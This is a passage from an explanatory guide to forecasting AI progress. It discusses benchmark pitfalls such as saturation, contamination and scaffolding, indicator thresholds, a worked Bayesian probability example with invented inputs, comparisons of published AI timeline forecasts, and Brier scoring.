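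Most of the quantitative evidence also came from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 results (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the record was equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. Costa doesn't blame METR, and credits its openness about its limitations with making the audit possible. But because the 52 results share one set of tasks and one method, they can all be wrong in the same way.

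Changes to a test can also make progress look faster. For the seven systems with horizons on both the original version of METR's test and version 1.1, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven systems are too few for precision, but at that rate, a doubling time of seven months on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. METR (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, so the effect on any one model was modest. The November update changed the tasks again, so a forecaster should compare only readings from the same version.

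Costa recommends a portfolio of measures, including reliability, cost, human preferences and results in real workplaces, because he found that none of the 16 kinds of measure he reviewed could replace the rest. His sample was selective and covered only public evidence, so his percentages don't describe the whole field, but the recommendation doesn't depend on them. Averaging four indicators halves the error if their errors are independent and equal in size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average still has 88% of the error of a single indicator, so three more charts built on METR's tasks would add little to the first.

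Averaging is useful only for indicators of the same skill. A good forecasting score can't make up for an AI's failure to negotiate, so the forecaster should keep scores for different skills separate and use the combination rule to interpret them.

### How a measure loses its meaning

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and it can no longer distinguish a small improvement from a large one. METR's earlier task set was saturated by March 2026. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. If a model solves half of 31 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. A forecaster should find a replacement while the old test still works and run both on the same models for a while.

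Contamination means that a model has seen the test, or something very close to it, in training. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair bugs in real software projects. Given only the description of a bug, models identified the faulty file far more often in projects that SWE-bench includes than in others, which suggests that they had memorized the code. Testing models against live opponents or on questions about the future protects well against contamination, because the answers don't exist yet.

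Differences in scaffolding (the harness around a model) can look like differences in ability, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Academic studies rarely give enough detail to rule this out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models and found that the typical one used models about 10 points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Among papers that gave a test date, the gap was only 3.5 points, or three months. Just 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. A published failure should therefore count for little unless the paper gives the model version, date, settings and budget.

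Capability also has no natural scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a mathematics test where one person gets six questions right and another gets four. The first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. The same problem affects claims that AI progress is speeding up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor had one of about 12 hours. That increase was larger than all previous progress in AI when measured in hours, but it was only 1.3 doublings.

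Two scales that agree may not independently confirm each other. Epoch AI found that, when its index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then imply a doubling every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. But people design new tests to distinguish the current best models, which the essay argues could distort both trends together.

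Thresholds are safer than growth rates because rescaling a score changes how fast it appears to rise, but not whether a system has beaten a human team. Where possible, thresholds should also use units that matter in themselves, such as contests won, dollars or hours of human work.

### Indicators, readings and thresholds

An asterisk marks a threshold based on judgement rather than on a baseline from a published test or definition. Each reading is for the best system with a published result. A threshold should count as crossed only after a second test with new tasks confirms the result.

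| Indicator | Current reading | Threshold | What crossing it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon, 50% reliability | About one working week | 500 hours* | Long technical projects are within reach, but often fail |
| METR horizon, 80% reliability | About 27 hours, inferred from benchmark trends | 2,000 hours* | Length no longer limits well-specified technical work |
| Horizon on real research work, 80% reliability | About 12 minutes at OpenAI | 8 hours* | Benchmark trends are becoming a fair guide to messy work |
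| Weakest strategic skill | No direct measure; no useful designs on METR's judgement task | Level of a typical professional* | Plans that need every skill become possible; large increase in the forecast |
| Business simulation | Behind a fixed-rule program in June 2026 | Beats the program | Basic long-range planning works; modest increase |
| Business simulation with live rivals | No comparison with expert teams | Beats experienced managers in 15 of 20 contests* | Strong evidence of an advantage in business |
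| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 80%* | AI can complete most such projects without human help |
| Multi-party negotiation | Cicero persuaded half as often as people | Matches experts who know it is an AI system* | A major social skill is no longer a bottleneck |
| Forecasting | Beat managers and three investors on Kickstarter projects | Beats the best human forecasters | Superhuman prediction; small increase |
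| Human share of decisions | People direct research and rescue failed tasks | Best use of the budget includes no human help | The system no longer needs people for that goal |
| Cost per completed task | No consistent series | Below an expert team's cost, including checks and failures* | The owner can expand the work by spending more |

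## Turn the evidence into a probability and revise it

A forecaster still has to turn indicator readings into a probability. The worked example below shows how to do this, but all of its inputs are invented, so the resulting probability is not a real estimate.

A forecaster wants to estimate the probability that an organisation relying on one AI system will, by the end of 2030, gain a general strategic advantage over rivals whose AI tools are a year older. Suppose this requires four skills: predicting events, negotiating, planning over years and resisting opponents' tricks. The forecaster gives each skill a 70% chance of reaching the required level by the end of 2029.

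### How much the skills depend on one another

The chance that all four arrive is 0.7^4, or 24%, if the arrivals are independent, and 70% if either all four arrive or none do.

A shared factor gives values in between. Suppose AI progress until 2029 is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the skills are independent once we know which it is:

| Chance of each skill if progress is fast | Chance of each skill if progress is slow | Chance of all four |
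|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 40% | 51% |

Each skill's overall chance is 70% in every row. In the third row, for example, the chance of all four arriving is ½ × 0.9^4 + ½ × 0.5^4. The forecaster can't use the correlations between benchmark scores directly in this calculation, because they compare models' scores and not the dates when skills become good enough. The forecaster uses the third row, where the correlation between any two arrivals is only 0.19 but the chance of all four is about 50% higher than if the arrivals were independent.

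### Filled gaps, wrong rules and slow deployment

People or tools may be able to supply one missing skill. The chance that exactly three skills arrive is 27%. If the organisation then has a 50% chance of getting the missing skill another way, its overall chance of having everything it needs rises from 36% to 49.5%.

The combination rule could also be wrong. The forecaster gives it a 75% chance of being right, in which case the chance of being ready is 49.5%. There is also a 10% chance that any two of the skills are enough, and at least two arrive with probability 84%. In the remaining 15% of cases, the goal requires something that isn't on the list and that nobody will have in time. The overall chance of being ready is therefore 0.75 × 49.5% + 0.10 × 84%, or about 45.5%.

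Finally, the organisation has to deploy the system, which takes money, testing and trust. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how long that takes. Narayanan expects AI's effects outside AI companies to be gradual, whatever happens inside them. Cotra replies that the slowest adopters determine when AI has replaced every job, but not when the first dangerous use occurs. The forecaster gives timely deployment a 60% chance, so the final forecast is 0.6 × 45.5%, or 27%.

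### Which input matters most

To find the most important input, the forecaster can change each one by 10 percentage points and leave the others alone:

| Input | Starting value | Forecast if 10 points lower | Forecast if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each skill | 70% | 21% | 35% |
| Chance of timely deployment | 60% | 23% | 32% |
| Chance that the rule is right | 75% | 24% | 30% |
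| Chance of filling one gap | 50% | 26% | 29% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the chance assigned to each skill, partly because all four chances change together. Dependence between the skills matters much less than it did at the start. Moving from independence to perfect dependence now raises the forecast only from 26% to 36%, because when the skills are independent, often only one is missing, and people or tools may fill that gap.

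A forecaster may know some inputs much better than others. If the true chance of timely deployment could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the forecast could be anywhere from 14% to 41%. In that case, deployment is the input to research first.

### Revising the forecast after one reading

Suppose that by June 2027 the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has risen from about 12 minutes to two hours. This reading is invented. The forecaster had decided beforehand that such a rise had a 60% chance if progress was fast and a 20% chance if it was slow. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of fast progress:

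> (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Repeating all the earlier steps with 75% in place of 50% raises the forecast from 27% to 35%.

The reading is evidence about the pace of progress, not about deployment or whether the list of skills is complete, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly to the final forecast. The rise is three times as likely under fast progress, and tripling the odds of the final forecast would wrongly give 53%.

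Without the rise, the probability of fast progress would fall to 33% and the forecast to 22%. The rise had a 40% chance overall, so the weighted average of the two possible revised forecasts is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 22%, or about 27%, which matches the original forecast. If a forecaster expects every possible result to raise the estimate, the estimate is already too low.

### How published forecasts are built

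The AI Futures Project relies more on trends in AI research than on a list of strategic skills. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. In November they all thought the first would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

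They extended a trend in how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them, which gives a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. Extending the company's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. They also applied Bayes' rule by computer, taking the simulated futures from their existing model and keeping only those in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026, the speedup they infer from METR's investigation. The median date in those futures is February 2027.

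The filter kept very few futures, because even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. Such a surprise should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only 55% confident in the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

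The 1.7-fold figure is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be between about 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The group had already changed its method in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any does. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and they extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. If AI now makes engineers twice as fast, uplift minus 1 is 1. If that number doubles every six months, it will be 4 in a year, and engineers will be five times as fast as they would be without AI. The forecaster still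 has to decide how much uplift would count as full automation.

Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, relies on the judgement of a panel of forecasters. It publishes their combined estimate with the range of individual estimates, so readers can see how much the forecasters disagree. In April, for example, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing over $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual estimates from 5% to 25%.

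The Forecasting Research Institute also asks people for their judgement, but surveys a much larger group of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

### How the dates have moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records the group's earlier revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025, 2030 in November 2025, and December 2030 in January 2026. Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. In April, versions of the group's model had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030, partly because the model might be wrong or incomplete. The worked forecast allows for the same kind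 of error by including a 25% chance that its rule is wrong.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and three months later the whole group expected one in 2027. Part of the apparent change comes from using a different milestone, because Kokotajlo's 2025 dates were for AGI or an intelligence explosion, not an automated researcher. In November, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

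It is a good sign when a forecaster's revisions go in both directions, because a long run in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the community's date for general AI on the prediction website Metaculus fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 forum post, concludes that anyone who can foresee their next revision should make it now.

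Earlier forecasts don't justify a standard correction, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked one set of expert predictions and found six milestones predicted too early and six too late. More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

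### How much of the gap comes from the milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that beats top experts around 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast AGI in 2050. Differing definitions explain only part of the 22-year gap.

The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is an easier standard than beating the top experts at virtually everything, so on skill alone the institute's milestone should come first. But the system must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. A generous allowance for the delay these conditions add might be five years, or about a quarter of the gap.

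The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's figures assume no slowdown. If its chance of AI that beats top experts by the end of 2028 is 50% on that assumption, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays it past then, the overall chance falls to about 38%. Removing both conditions moves both forecasts later, so it doesn't close the gap between them.

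New evidence explains a little more of the difference between the forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. But Kokotajlo's August forecast also came before that report, and it already predicted a date decades earlier than the panel's.

Most of the gap therefore reflects real disagreement, partly about what test results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that two people who expect the same benchmark scores can still disagree about dates if one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. It considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. The panel also underestimated benchmark progress. Its median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while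 the survey was still open.

Asking people what they would conclude from a given result can separate these disagreements. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot survey, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast how much AI progress would speed up if models got certain test results. If two people still disagree after assuming the same result, more benchmark data won't resolve their disagreement.

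In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position closer to the AI Futures Project's, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility. He also thinks many of November's revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

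None of these milestones is general strategic advantage, but a forecaster can use the views behind them to choose inputs for the worked forecast. Someone who leans towards the panel might give each skill a 30% chance (50% with fast progress and 10% with slow), which gives a forecast of 6%. Someone who leans towards the AI Futures Project might use 90% (100% with fast progress and 80% with slow), which gives 42%.

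### Common errors and how to notice them

Many people judge AI by its best or worst demonstration, but both are misleading for most goals. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that the best performance matters more when one success is enough, as with a proof that others can check, and the worst matters more when one failure could be a catastrophe. Suppose a plan has four tasks that must all succeed. An AI system succeeds 95% of the time at each of three tasks but 40% at the fourth, while people succeed 80% of the time at each. The AI alone would complete the plan 34% of the time and people alone 41%, but giving each task to whichever is better at it raises this to 69%. A forecaster is probably giving too much weight to the best or worst demonstration if their argument depends on one famous success or blunder and they can't say how often it happens.

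Another error is treating today's gaps as fixed. Philosophical Multicore describes the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who worked hard to learn special prompting techniques and found within a couple of years that the skill no longer mattered much. A warning sign is a multi-year plan in which AI does what it is good at now and people do everything else. The worked forecast makes a mild version of this mistake by assuming the unlisted requirement has no chance of being met in time. Assuming a 50% chance would have raised the forecast from 27% to 30%.

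Forecasters can also count correlated tests more than once. Suppose three charts all show the rise in research task length, and each would be three times as likely under fast progress. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 27, which raises the probability of fast progress to 96% and the forecast to 41%. If all three come from the same data, they should count as one piece of evidence, which leaves the figures at 75% and 35%. Forecasters can check for this by asking which evidence they would lose if one report turned out to be wrong. A mistake in the data about Anthropic would affect several of the AI Futures Project's methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

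Forecasters may also be tempted to change the milestone after the fact. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she decided over the summer that her prediction had been proved wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. People who start debating what a question meant only after seeing the result may be choosing the meaning that suits them.

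A written definition makes it harder to move the threshold unnoticed. Anthropic's July 2026 policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. They disagree about the measurement but use the same threshold.

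A milestone can become harder to reach even if its wording stays the same. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a proposal to track the share of live software issues on the website GitHub that AI resolves. As AI learns to fix one kind of bug, people use it on all bugs of that kind, which leaves the ones it can't fix. The share could then stay flat while AI improves a great deal. A fixed set of old issues would avoid this problem, but AI developers could train their models on it.

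### Scoring with a Brier score

Once questions resolve, the forecaster can measure their accuracy with the Brier score, in which lower is better:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome (1 or 0).

In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), so their Brier scores were (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, so that forecast scores 0.86.

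One bad score doesn't prove a forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. Todd's wider comparison is stronger evidence that the forecasts were unreasonable, because so many of them erred in the same direction.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 27% chance and reports 27% can expect a score of 0.27 × 0.73² + 0.73 × 0.27², or 0.197. Reporting 5% to look cautious would worsen the expected score to 0.246, and reporting 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

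The Brier score is less useful for very unlikely events. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and scored 0.95. Someone who had given it a 0.1% chance would have scored 1.00, which is barely worse, even though their forecast was 23 times lower. A logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event forecast at probability p happens, separates the two forecasts better, with penalties of 3.8 and 6.9.

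The worked question resolves only once, at the end of 2030, and will score either 0.53 or 0.07, so the forecaster will learn too little from it, too late. The forecaster should also write a few dozen questions that resolve within a year, such as whether the research task length will pass two hours by June, and record each probability with its date and reasons. These questions should cover different skills, because one unexpectedly fast year could make every forecast about AI progress look bad at once.

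AI can provide a second opinion on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from a benchmark that scores forecasts against real events. The margins of error overlap too much to show that AI is more accurate than superforecasters. Still, a large difference between the model's answer and the forecaster's would be a good reason to recheck the inputs.
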